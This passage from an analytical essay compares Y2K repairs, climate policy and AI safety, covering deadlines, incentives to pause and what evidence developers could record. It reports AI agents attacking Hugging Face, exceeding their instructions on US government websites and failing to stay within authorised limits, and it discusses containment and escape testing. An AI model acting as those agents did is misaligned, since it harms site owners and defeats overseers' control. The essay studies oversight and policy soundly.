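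Lost credibility is a worse problem when the harm would be sudden. Suppose the chance of an irreversible AI disaster is 20% a year. That would be an appalling risk, and anyone who knew of it should warn people, but there would still be a 51% chance of three years in a row without a disaster. Most of the public would by then see the person giving the warning as a crank. Climate scientists can point to heat waves and rising temperatures, but people who expect an AI disaster without much warning may have little evidence to show until it happens.

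A quiet period is still some evidence that the risk is lower. The LessWrong post *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposes that worried readers reconsider their views that year. Someone who puts the risk at 20% a year expects a 64% chance of two quiet years, while someone who puts it at 1% expects a 98% chance. If two years pass quietly, an observer who was undecided between these views should lower the odds of the 20% view by about a third. That is a reason to worry less, but it is far from enough to dismiss the danger.

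*AI 2027* shows that putting a year in a title can be awkward. In January 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland's medians were years later than 2027, so anyone who disliked the scenario could say that they had given up on that date. By November both medians were 2027, for a harder milestone. The reaction was almost the opposite, and thezvi worried that some people were taking the news too far.

A reader who judged the forecasters by their title would have lost confidence in January and regained it in November, although the title had not changed. Kokotajlo and Lifland were right to publish revisions in both directions and explain them. Politicians using the "12 years" slogan avoided this problem because they kept counting down to 2030 while scientists revised the carbon budget behind it. They looked more consistent but were less honest about how uncertain the date was.

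The objection to extending deadlines has to be applied more carefully to AI. Slowing development moves the capability deadline itself, just as cutting emissions makes a carbon budget last longer, and this isn't evasive if alignment research continues in the meantime. OpenAI's reliance on closed environments for models whose alignment it cannot yet trust is more like solar geoengineering. It reduces the danger today without making the models any better aligned, so it also only postpones the problem. Only alignment research can remove the need for containment, and until it does, developers have to keep every stronger model contained.

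Developers could also move the deadline by interpreting their thresholds generously. Anthropic and METR's Ajeya Cotra have already reached different conclusions about whether the company's models had crossed its threshold for speeding up research. Their judgements came months apart and the evidence is hard to interpret, so the difference doesn't show bad faith, but it does show how easily people can disagree about whether the deadline has arrived. Such disagreement is much harder over a measured temperature and impossible over a calendar date. If harm is sudden, misjudging the threshold matters more than climate overshoot does, because nobody can cross it temporarily and then return.

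Tunnel vision is a risk for AI too. Legislators who believe they have one year may concentrate on preventing an AI takeover and neglect lost jobs, surveillance or fraud. Those priorities are reasonable if everyone might die next year, but if the deadline turns out to be ten years away, people will have lived with the neglected problems for a decade. Haste could also harm alignment work. Y2K teams that hurried introduced new faults, and a developer in a hurry might accept automated alignment research that looks convincing but contains unnoticed errors.

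If harm comes suddenly, a government that waits for visible damage may be too late. That strengthens the case for emergency powers, but it also makes them easier to abuse. Hinton used a short deadline to call for action by Congress, but a company or a general could use the same deadline to argue for building powerful AI before a rival does, with fewer checks. *Pacing the Frontier*, which AI company employees signed, partly avoids this problem because it names no year and makes a specific request. An opponent can still disagree with that request, but would find it hard to turn it into a reason for going faster.

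## Who had reason to do the work

Companies and governments repaired their software for 2000 without a treaty obliging them to, mostly because an organisation that ignored the fault would suffer much of the damage itself. Getting a company to emit less CO2 or slow its AI development is harder, because the company profits from carrying on and shares the harm with everyone else.

### A fault that nobody profited from

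A bank with the date fault risked miscalculating its own loans and losing customers. It could remove most of that risk by repairing its own software, whatever other banks did, and leaving the fault alone saved it only the money it would have spent on programmers. The New York Stock Exchange, which had a great deal to lose, had finished its repairs by the end of 1996. The work took seven years and cost $30 million, according to a British parliamentary briefing that Thomas quotes.

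Organisations paid for most of the work themselves. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts American spending at about $100 billion, of which the federal government spent $8.5 billion. The UN-backed International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) estimated that private organisations worldwide had spent $200 billion. Poorer countries received a little over $100 million in aid and $169 million in World Bank loans for repairs. These are rough estimates, but international help was clearly a tiny part of the total.

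Self-interest had little effect until senior managers knew about the problem. In a British survey of 535 organisations in May 1995, 70% of IT managers were fully aware of it, but only 15% of senior managers were. Only 8% of the organisations had carried out a full audit.

Some people profited from the alarm. Thomas writes that suppliers forced customers into unnecessary upgrades and some refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock. This wasted money, but at least it pushed customers towards doing too much rather than too little.

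### How others added pressure

A bank that failed would also hurt its customers and trading partners, and it might not spend enough to protect them. Other organisations made up some of the shortfall, often because they could have been harmed too.

By 1997, most audit firms had told their clients to get every critical system certified as ready for 2000. Otherwise, the auditors might not be able to approve the accounts on the assumption that the company would stay in business. The warning set off a flurry of repairs, and Thomas concludes that changes to audit standards and regulation get the attention of company boards.

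Visa estimated that 1.3 million outlets worldwide still could not handle cards expiring in 2000 and prepared to fine the banks responsible every month until they fixed the fault. Thomas puts the fines at up to £10,000 a month, but the news report he quotes gives a range of £600 to £100,000, depending on a bank's volume of business. A Visa executive said the purpose was to protect the brand.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission reminded public companies that its anti-fraud rules covered what they told investors about Y2K. It also took action against brokers who failed to report how ready they were. Multinational companies pressed for repairs in the foreign countries where they operated, and the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem thought that forecasters had underestimated the companies' influence.

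Companies were more reluctant to share what they had learned. John Koskinen, who chaired the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, says in Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* that lawyers had warned finance and telecommunications companies that exchanging Y2K information with competitors might break antitrust law. The lawyers also warned that anyone who passed on incorrect information could be sued.

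In 1998, the Justice Department said that sharing information to solve the problem did not by itself raise an antitrust issue. That October, Congress gave companies limited legal protection in the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act. GAO reports that several large telecommunications companies then offered to help smaller ones, and that electricity companies held regional conferences on faults they had found. A 1999 act limited lawsuits over Y2K failures themselves. That may have weakened one reason to make repairs, but a company that neglected them still had to pay for its own breakdown.

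Koskinen's council relied on persuasion more than orders. It set up over 25 working groups, each for a sector such as electricity or pharmaceuticals, and worked with more than 250 organisations. When it invited every state to send its Y2K coordinator to a meeting, Koskinen expected governors without a coordinator to appoint one quickly to avoid embarrassment.

He also helped arrange a UN meeting in December 1998. He remembers 100 countries attending, while GAO and the International Y2K Cooperation Center say there were more than 120. The Center opened in February 1999, less than eleven months before the deadline. It sent bulletins to people in over 170 countries about every ten days and organised regional conferences, but it had no power over governments. By its own account, it helped others solve the problem more efficiently rather than solving it itself.

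All this gave organisations good reasons to make repairs, but not to admit failures. On the Center's website, 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many there.

### Why carbon emissions are different

A power company earns money by burning coal, and the CO2 it emits causes warming that affects everyone. Suppose a tonne of CO2 does £200 of harm worldwide, and a country that suffers 1% of that harm could avoid emitting the tonne for £50. The world would gain £150, but the country would spend £50 to save itself £2. It does better to keep emitting and hope that others cut back, which economists call free-riding. A country also cannot protect its own climate just by cutting its own emissions, whereas a bank could protect its own accounts from Y2K by repairing its own software.

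Y2K work was also temporary. The Senate committee closed on 29 February 2000, the Center planned to close the next day, and the President's Council shut after the leap day, as Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000) reports. But the world has to stay at net zero after reaching it, so every later government will face the same temptation to leave the work to others.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Y2K* thinks the continuing cost is the main obstacle to dealing with greenhouse gases. He points out that companies solved acid rain and ozone depletion with one-time investments that they had several years to make. People are making the same kind of investment in solar power plants, but they are not paying indefinitely to remove as much CO2 as their fuel produces. The distinction is useful because a one-time cost makes free-riding easier to overcome. It does not remove the temptation,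 though, and governments still needed a treaty to protect the ozone layer.

### What AI developers gain and risk

AI developers have some of the bank's reasons to act. If a model deletes a customer's files or breaks into another company, its developer may lose business and face an investigation, so developers have good commercial reasons to correct misbehaviour in the models they sell today. They have less commercial reason to fund research on failures that only much stronger models could cause, because those failures would harm everyone and might never happen.

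If the failure would kill everyone, the developer's own staff have an obvious reason to prevent it. But stopping work at one company may not reduce the danger much if its rivals carry on. The table gives invented chances of an irreversible failure for two equally advanced developers.

| | Rival pauses | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer pauses** | 4% | 9% |
| **Developer carries on** | 9% | 10% |

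A developer's own pause lowers the danger by five percentage points if its rival also pauses. If the rival continues, the pause lowers the danger by only one point, and the developer falls behind. If the developer would accept falling behind for a three-point reduction, it will pause when it is sure that its rival will too. The two companies therefore mainly need a way to check each other's promises.

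A greedier developer might give up ground only if doing so reduced the danger by six percentage points. It would carry on whatever its rival did, so only an enforceable rule would stop it. It would still prefer that both had to pause, because the danger would fall from 10% to 4% and neither would lose ground to the other. Both kinds of developer can therefore sincerely call for everyone to slow down, so we can't tell from the call which kind is making it.

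AI companies also do much of the alignment research themselves, and they fund it through the same business that builds stronger models. Training a stronger model brings the capability deadline closer, even if the company uses the model for alignment research, whereas a consultancy that repaired a bank's software had no effect on when 1 January 2000 arrived.

Amodei defends Anthropic's part in this as a "race to the top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and competitors have to copy them. When new recruits chose Anthropic for a particular practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. Skilled staff may be the closest thing AI companies have to the auditors of 1997, because companies need them and they can refuse to join.

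Anthropic's critics doubt that this justifies building the most powerful models. thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as better practices, and that those practices are still badly inadequate. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place, as Amodei admits. That is a strong objection to staying in front, though a company far behind would probably have less influence over its rivals.

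### Pauses and pledges in 2026

OpenAI has shown that a leading developer can pause training without a law requiring it. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company did so twice in three months. The first pause, in the summer, came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI paused training again on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on government websites.

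There were commercial costs too. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also putting off its stock market listing while it continued its safety work.

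The September halt lasted six days, but OpenAI did not announce that it had resumed training until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It had used the time to tighten security and have teams of AI agents look for ways out of their closed environments. A rival that had agreed to pause for as long as OpenAI did could have waited three weeks too long if it had relied on public announcements. OpenAI has been more open about incidents and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

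Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is consistent with the table, in which pausing alone achieves little. But it also means that the company's commitment to pause is weakest when competition is most intense.

In November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next major model by at least six weeks, to January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei said that the company wanted stronger safeguards first and that no safety incident had caused the delay. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after raising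 $81.3 billion in its stock market listing, so it was willing to risk disappointing its new shareholders.

The delay lasted six weeks, about a ninth of a year, while Amodei has argued for "an extra year or two". Smaller research projects also continued during the delay. Developers can evidently manage short pauses on their own, but nobody has yet tested whether one would stop for a year while its rivals carried on.

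The companies themselves say they need help with that. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span on 12 September. They repeated the call on 30 November. Amodei wanted Congress to require independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a new model to build the next one. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Yet eleven weeks after the September statements, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), reprinted from the news site Axios.

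President Trump has resisted such limits. In September he said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" and claimed that people wanted to stop its progress because it was far ahead of China. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that large companies could absorb the fixed costs of compliance but that businesses making many small custom models could not.

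Sacks is right to look at who would benefit, because a company can want both safer AI and fewer competitors. But his objection mainly concerns which developers the rules should cover. Congress could exempt small models, although Ya Libnan notes that safety advocates also worry about models that anyone can download and alter.

Trump signed a voluntary accord with six AI companies on 29 September. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the accord's terms. The White House was then considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. By December, the White House had set deadlines instead. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal monitoring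 team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to have a board committee review its compliance by then.

These dates make broken promises easier to notice. But an auditor in 1997 could refuse to approve accounts that a company needed, whereas a company that ignores a critical audit under a voluntary accord faces mainly embarrassment. Koskinen found embarrassment useful with state governors, but they could appoint a Y2K coordinator without giving up a lead over their rivals.

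### Whether Y2K shows the coordination AI needs

The LessWrong post *Y2K* expresses hope that countries will cooperate over human-level AI as they did over the date fault. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, countries cooperated so well because the fault threatened all of them and each depended on others. A country therefore gained little from repairing its own systems if its suppliers failed.

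People do not yet agree that AI is a common threat in this sense, and Trump thinks the fears are overblown. Each developer has reason to want its rivals' models to be safe, because everyone may suffer if one developer's AI escapes control. But while a bank gave away very little by explaining its date repairs to another bank, information that would make a rival's AI model safer may also make it more capable. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report for a similar reason.

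The post also notes that Y2K, unlike alignment, had no adversary and a definite end. One commenter adds that organisations had about three years to budget for Y2K and could repair each system at any point in that time. AI developers do not know how long they have.

US officials had similar doubts. When GAO proposed in 2000 to apply the lessons of Y2K to other computing problems, OMB replied that Y2K had been much simpler than computer security because it was a finite problem with a fixed deadline, the threat did not keep changing, and it needed no long-term research. GAO agreed that Y2K was unusual, but thought strong central leadership would help with the other problems too. Alignment differs from Y2K in all the ways OMB listed, so leadership alone is unlikely to be enough.

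Y2K is therefore good evidence that governments can help organisations act in their own interest by spreading information and removing legal obstacles. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to this kind of cooperation in September, when they promised to share information about the dangers of AI. Each country can use it to protect itself without falling behind. A joint slowdown would require both countries to give up progress they want, which no country had to do for Y2K.

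## Judging the effort afterwards

When 1 January 2000 passed quietly, the people who had repaired the software said their work had succeeded, while critics who had called it a waste said they had been right. They still disagree, largely because nobody collected the evidence that would have settled the question. AI developers and their critics could end up in the same argument, but they can still decide what evidence to record.

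### What the repairs cost

Thomas puts the worldwide cost at between $300 billion and $500 billion, and warns that the figure is "not well evidenced".

One way to estimate the cost of the Y2K repair is to multiply lines of code by a price per line. *Costs of Y2K*, a lecture slide, uses an estimate by the research firm Gartner that 225 billion lines needed fixing. At the 1996 price of about $1.10 a line, the total is roughly $250 billion. At three cents a line, close to the later price, it is less than $7 billion. The lower figure is surely too low, because it leaves out new equipment and much of the testing. Still, the result depends so heavily on which year's price is used that it can hardly count as a measurement.

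Reported spending does not easily add up to the usual range either. The International Y2K Cooperation Center estimated that private organisations spent $200 billion, so governments would have had to spend another $100 billion to reach even the lower end. That seems a lot, given that the US federal government spent $8.5 billion.

It is also unclear how much spending to count as Y2K spending. Suppose a company replaces a $1,000 computer two years before the end of its five-year life. The company loses about $400 of use, but its accounts may show $1,000 of Y2K spending. A firm critic writing as John Q (2006) concedes in *The misallocation of scepticism* that the new computers were worth something, but complains that organisations scrapped valuable equipment too early.

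### The sceptical case

That critic is the Australian economist John Quiggin, who had argued before 2000 that the danger was overblown. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) accepts that the fault existed and that a few mission-critical systems needed repair in advance. He thinks organisations should have used "fix on failure" for almost everything else, correcting problems only after they occurred. On his account, most of the money they spent specifically on Y2K was wasted.

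Quiggin first argues that software errors are common, so organisations using computers already know how to work around them. Where failure is intolerable, engineers add independent backups or make the equipment fail safely, as when the barriers at a level crossing drop if the power goes off. Dates had always caused mistakes, so a competent designer would not let anything vital depend on them. Quiggin found the fear about microprocessors inside lifts and factory machines especially weak, because a device that loses the date whenever someone changes its battery would already have failed if it needed the right date to work.

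Quiggin also thought the events of 1999 should have reassured people. Many organisations, some of them badly prepared, began their 2000 financial year during 1999. Gartner had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would happen in 1999, which implied nearly twice as many in 2000. Quiggin knew of no reported failures of critical systems in 1999, so by that ratio there would be none in 2000 either.

That calculation is slightly too simple. If failures were independent and people should have expected three critical ones in 1999, there was still a 5% chance of seeing none, and they should then have expected five or six in 2000. A quiet 1999 was good evidence against hundreds of critical failures, but not against a handful. Many organisations had also repaired their most important systems by then, so the quiet year partly resulted from the work that Quiggin was questioning.

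His best evidence comes from places that did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Repairs there covered only critical systems. In November, a British body called Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. The American and Australian governments planned to withdraw non-essential embassy staff from some unprepared countries, and partly did so. Yet these countries had no serious trouble, and schools and small firms that had ignored the problem reopened in January with few difficulties.

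The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion suggested that small businesses had not reported problems they could fix quickly. It cited surveys in which over 70% of companies had experienced Y2K glitches before the new year, almost all without the public noticing. Quiggin treats this as a concession, because if small firms corrected their problems so quickly that nobody noticed, fix on failure had worked for them.

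Quiggin attributes the overspending to managers' incentive to avoid blame. A manager who recommended waiting could expect modest credit for saving money, but blame or even a lawsuit if something broke. Recommending that everything be checked was safe, because the manager could always attribute a quiet new year to the checks. He thinks the fear of lawsuits helps explain why alarm was greatest in the English-speaking countries, which rely more on lawsuits.

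### The replies

One reply is that countries such as Italy benefited from repairs made elsewhere. An article in The Conversation points out that suppliers released their patches worldwide, so the work of those who prepared also protected others who had not. This explanation works well for widely sold software, but less well for programs that a bank or ministry had written for itself, which no outside supplier could simply patch.

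Another reply is that late starters could do the same work for less. At first nobody knew which parts of a power station or lift might contain a dangerous date fault. The International Y2K Cooperation Center says that by 1999 early testing had shown which equipment was likely to fail, and that powerful tools for checking code appeared that year. Serious risks turned out to occur in only a few situations, and countries that started in 1999 did not have to repeat the search for them.

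The third reply is that those who spent less had less to repair. In a January 2000 interview on the Co-Intelligence Institute's website, Koskinen, the council's chairman, said that some smaller organisations and governments relied less on complicated systems, and that many of their systems were barely affected or could be repaired quickly and cheaply.

Quiggin answers all of these points. He calls the claim about dependence on computers absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. If the usual account was right, he argues, countries with old mainframes should have had the worst trouble. He also doubts that sharing information could have helped much if, as people said at the time, every device needed its own check. Finally, he asks why Australia did not wait and copy others if doing so was so effective.

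A single country can save money by waiting, but if every country waits, nobody makes the patches or tools for the others to copy. The Center says that the early starters were those who depended most on technology and could not risk waiting. This justifies early work by large banks and software suppliers, but not a small shop paying a consultant in 1998 to examine a machine that the manufacturer had already tested.

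### Spending per telephone line

The Center tried to answer its critics with a comparison of spending in 50 countries. It had no count of each country's digital systems, so it used telephone lines as a substitute. Thomas quotes these three results:

| Country | Spending in 1999 | Telephone lines in 1997 | Spending per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | About $195 |
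| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | $38 |

The United States spent nearly 14 times as much as Italy in total, but only twice as much per line. The smaller gap per line is evidence against the idea that Italy did almost nothing. Across all the countries compared, spending ranged from $2 a line in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden. Sweden's place at the top counts against Quiggin's claim that only English-speaking countries made a systematic, large-scale official effort.

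But the comparison covers only 1999, and the United States had started years earlier. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem estimated total American spending at $100 billion, or about $580 a line. If Italy had spent nothing before 1999, the gap would be six to one rather than two to one. Italy probably had spent something, and the American figures come from different sources, so six to one is close to an upper limit. A table for 1999 alone makes late starters look more similar to early ones than they were.

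The number of telephone lines also doesn't measure how old a country's software was or what the country got for its money. The Center found that countries with more telephones per person generally spent proportionately more, and inferred that they had more complicated systems to repair. But those countries were also richer, so they could more easily afford unnecessary work.

Above all, the comparison doesn't include results. Knowing whether the extra $98 a line prevented any failures would require knowing how many the United States and Italy had, and how many the United States would have had if it had spent less. By 4 January 2000, 142 countries had sent the Center reports on their condition, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *IYCC Conference Call (5)* (2000). But the countries were reporting on themselves, and Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* quotes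 Senator Bob Bennett as saying that many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their Y2K problems. The lack of reported failures in countries that did little is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, though no country could have hidden a national power cut.

### A real fault and a disputed bill

People who ask whether Y2K was "real" may want to know whether unrepaired software would have failed, or whether the last part of the spending was worth it. Much of the dispute mixes up these two questions.

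Tests before the date showed that the fault was real. When people set their systems' clocks forward, some important systems stopped. Thomas adds that the British military found a fault that would have stopped its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing, and that the US Coast Guard found errors that would have made ships lose steering control.

Quiggin does not really dispute this. Twenty-five years after the event, he wrote in a blog post, *Y2K: Apocalypse averted or pointless panic?*, that few people had changed their minds. In the comments, a former software engineer describes finding date faults in systems that handled medical tests for millions of patients. The samples were perishable, so even a short failure would have created an urgent backlog. Another programmer recalls filling out a compliance report for a calculator program that never used the date. Quiggin replied that the repairs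 had succeeded for large organisations with critical systems that needed correct dates, but that the same approach had wasted a lot of other people's time and money.

Whether a particular repair was worth making depends on more than whether the system had the fault. In rough terms, an organisation should repair a system in advance if:

**Cost of checking and repairing now < chance of failure × (cost of emergency repair + harm in the meantime)**

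In an invented example, a shop and a medical laboratory each have a 10% chance of failure. A full check would cost the shop $2,000 and a failure would cost it $3,000, so the shop should wait, at an expected loss of $300. The laboratory should pay $200,000 for its check now, because a failure would do $5 million of harm, which makes the expected cost of waiting $500,000.

A clock test can show that a system will fail, but it reveals little about the harm that would follow. The International Y2K Cooperation Center admits that people too rarely asked "So what?" when they heard that a system was not ready. Y2K failures in equipment run by microprocessors often gave managers wrong information without disrupting the service.

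The number of simultaneous failures also matters. A shop loses little by waiting for a failure if a technician can come the next day, but not if ten thousand other shops need the same technician. Thomas considers Y2K serious because it could have made many unrelated systems fail at once. Quiggin expected the failures to be spread out over time, and many were. Fix on failure was a better policy once the large organisations had repaired their systems, because technicians had fewer failures left to fix.

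Defenders of the spending often answer only the first question. The column in Communications of the ACM includes a guess that 99% of the repair money was well spent, on the grounds that money that corrects a fault is not wasted. But a repair that works can cost more than the failure it prevents. Koskinen told his interviewer that he knew of no bank, power company or telephone company that thought it could have managed with half the money. Early repairs made most sense for these organisations, so their satisfaction is weak evidence about whether schools and shops spent well.

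Before 2000, the US Department of Commerce expected problems in small businesses and schools to be limited and fairly easy to fix. It also predicted that some firms would spend too much and others too little. That is probably the best summary of what happened, but nobody knows how much of the spending was excessive. To find out, an organisation could have left a random sample of its low-risk systems unrepaired and compared the costs. According to Quiggin, Australia accounted for A$12 billion of spending in a self-congratulatory 17-page report that made no attempt to weigh costs against benefits.

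### Why a quiet new year proved so little

*A precautionary tale* (Phillimore and Davison, 2002) treats the Y2K effort as an example of the precautionary principle, the idea of acting against a possible danger before its size is certain. Phillimore and Davison noticed that hardly anyone afterwards discussed whether the huge cost had been justified. The usual response was that it had been worth it "just to be on the safe side".

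In a Slate article, Davison gives his own version of the prevention paradox, in which people who prevent a harm no longer have the evidence that they succeeded. A quiet day can be weak evidence that the danger was small. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the Y2K danger was large or small. If it was small, a quiet new year was 99% likely in any country. If it was large, a quiet new year was perhaps 90% likely in a country that had made thorough repairs, but only 20% likely in a country that had done nothing. A quiet new year in the well-prepared country should then raise the chance that the danger was small from 50% to just 52%, while a quiet new year in the unprepared country should raise it from 50% to 83%.

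This is why people arguing about Y2K keep returning to Italy. If patches and tools from abroad gave the unprepared country a 70% chance of a quiet new year even with a large danger, its quiet new year should raise the probability that the danger was small only to 59%. These figures are invented, but Quiggin and his critics disagree largely about whether the chance of a quiet new year despite a large danger was nearer 20% or 70%.

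Two jokes about Y2K, one defending the repair work and one mocking it, both describe protection against a harm that never came. Arthur (2000), in *What Is Today's Most Important Unreported Story?*, imagines a German town in the year 1000 that hires expensive rat preventers and then complains because no rats came. In the BBC's *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago*, a sceptic named Finkelstein compares the defenders of the work to a man selling tiger repellent in a London high street, who boasts that no customer has been hurt. The difference is that people in Arthur's town had already seen rats in the town hall basement, while nobody had seen a tiger in London. Y2K testers had likewise found real faults, but they couldn't tell how many more failures there would have been without the repairs.

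### Y2K as a reason to ignore climate warnings

Phillimore and Davison found it odd that companies and governments had championed precaution against Y2K while routinely opposing it for environmental problems such as global warming. According to Slate, they attributed the difference partly to Y2K having a fixed end date and to the computer industry being used to constant upgrades. Davison adds that people saw Y2K as a simple design error, whereas climate change raises arguments about how people should live, eat and travel.

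People then used Y2K's quiet outcome to dismiss environmental warnings. Times Higher Education's *Time to speak up against the doom merchants*, a column written soon after the new year, lists decades of warnings about pollution, over-population and global warming, then cites Y2K as a recent scare that failed to come true. According to The Conversation, climate change deniers and opponents of vaccination often cite Y2K as proof that experts should not be trusted. Thomas thinks this conclusion is completely wrong.

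The argument fails even if the Y2K sceptics are right. In *An echo of Y2K*, the same economist, writing as John Q (2009), calls Y2K largely spurious and climate change "all too real". He complains that governments spent billions on Y2K without a serious scientific study, relying on anecdotes and on consultants who stood to profit. Climate scientists have published research for decades, and governments have still done too little. Someone who accepts his view of Y2K should ask for better evidence before acting, and that evidence exists for climate change.

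Climate predictions are also easier to judge than those for Y2K because people have not prevented the warming, so scientists can compare their predictions with measured temperatures. The largest failures predicted for Y2K did not happen, either because they were never going to or because programmers repaired the code first.

### What to record about AI

Suppose 2035 arrives and no AI system has done irreversible harm. People who described alignment as a race could say that their warnings made developers slow down. Alignment researchers could say that their methods worked, and sceptics could say that the danger never existed. Others could argue that the capability deadline has not arrived yet. That last argument was not available after Y2K, because everyone knew the date of the deadline.

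Dated predictions would help, but only if the two sides predict different outcomes. In January 1999, The Christian Science Monitor's *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'* reported a forecast that half of Japan's companies would suffer a mission-critical failure, compared with 15% in the United States. Japan had no failures on that scale, so the forecast was wrong, unless many companies there made repairs in the remaining months. Shortly before the rollover, the Cooperation Center predicted many errors with a "moderate" combined effect, according to E-Commerce Times. Quiggin had also predicted little trouble. The result fitted both forecasts, so it could not settle their dispute over what would have happened without the repairs.

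Forecasters on AI should therefore say what they expect with and without the safety work. For example, a worried researcher might predict that a new model will break its operator's rules in 30% of a fixed set of tests before alignment training and 3% afterwards, while a sceptic predicts 4% before and 3% afterwards. They agree about the finished model, so watching it in use cannot show who was right, but a hundred tests of the model before alignment training probably could.

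Developers would have to run those tests and save the results before they correct anything. They should record how many tests they ran and how many failures they found. A list of alarming Y2K faults shows that the fault was real, but Kraft's count of about three faulty controllers out of 832 also shows how common it was. An outside expert should write down at the time how much harm each failure could have done. Unless OpenAI keeps the test records and GPT-6.1 Astra, the model whose release it shelved, nobody will be able to check critics' later claims that the model would have been harmless.

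This method may be too dangerous once an unaligned model is strong enough to do irreversible harm, because it requires running the model to see what happens. Records from weaker models would still be useful, but the two sides already disagree about how much can be learned from them.

Comparisons between developers could provide other evidence. The arguments about Italy show what someone would need to know to make them fair:

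| What made Y2K hard to judge | What to record about each AI developer |
|---|---|
| Patches protected organisations that had done little | Which safety methods it took from others, and when |
| Late starters paid less for the same work | When it did the work and what each part cost |
| Some countries depended less on computers | How capable its models are and what people use them for |
| Many failures went unreported | Every incident that meets a shared definition, with outside checks |
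| Spending on repairs also bought general upgrades | Spending on alignment, separate from ordinary product work |

Even with good records, serious incidents may be too rare to compare. Suppose a careful developer averages one serious incident a year and a careless developer averages two. In about 39% of years, the careful developer would have at least as many as the careless one. Smaller failures happen more often and would reveal a difference sooner, but they are useful only if they have the same causes as serious ones.

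None of this would show whether the last part of the safety work was worth its cost. To find out, a developer could remove one safeguard from a random half of its low-risk tasks and compare the results with the other half. If there is no difference, it can spend the money elsewhere. It should not try this where a single failure could be irreversible, for the same reason that Quiggin excluded mission-critical systems from fix on failure.

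Someone independent also has to keep the records. AI companies have commercial reasons to withhold evidence, as with Anthropic's redactions to METR's report. They could deposit a sealed copy of the evidence with an outside body, which would publish it once it no longer helped competitors. Quiggin also recommends giving somebody the official job of arguing against the consensus, as the Catholic Church once did when it considered a new saint. AI probably needs two such people, one to question companies' claims that their models are safe and another to question safety teams' claims that every precaution is necessary, since some in each group may agree too readily among themselves.
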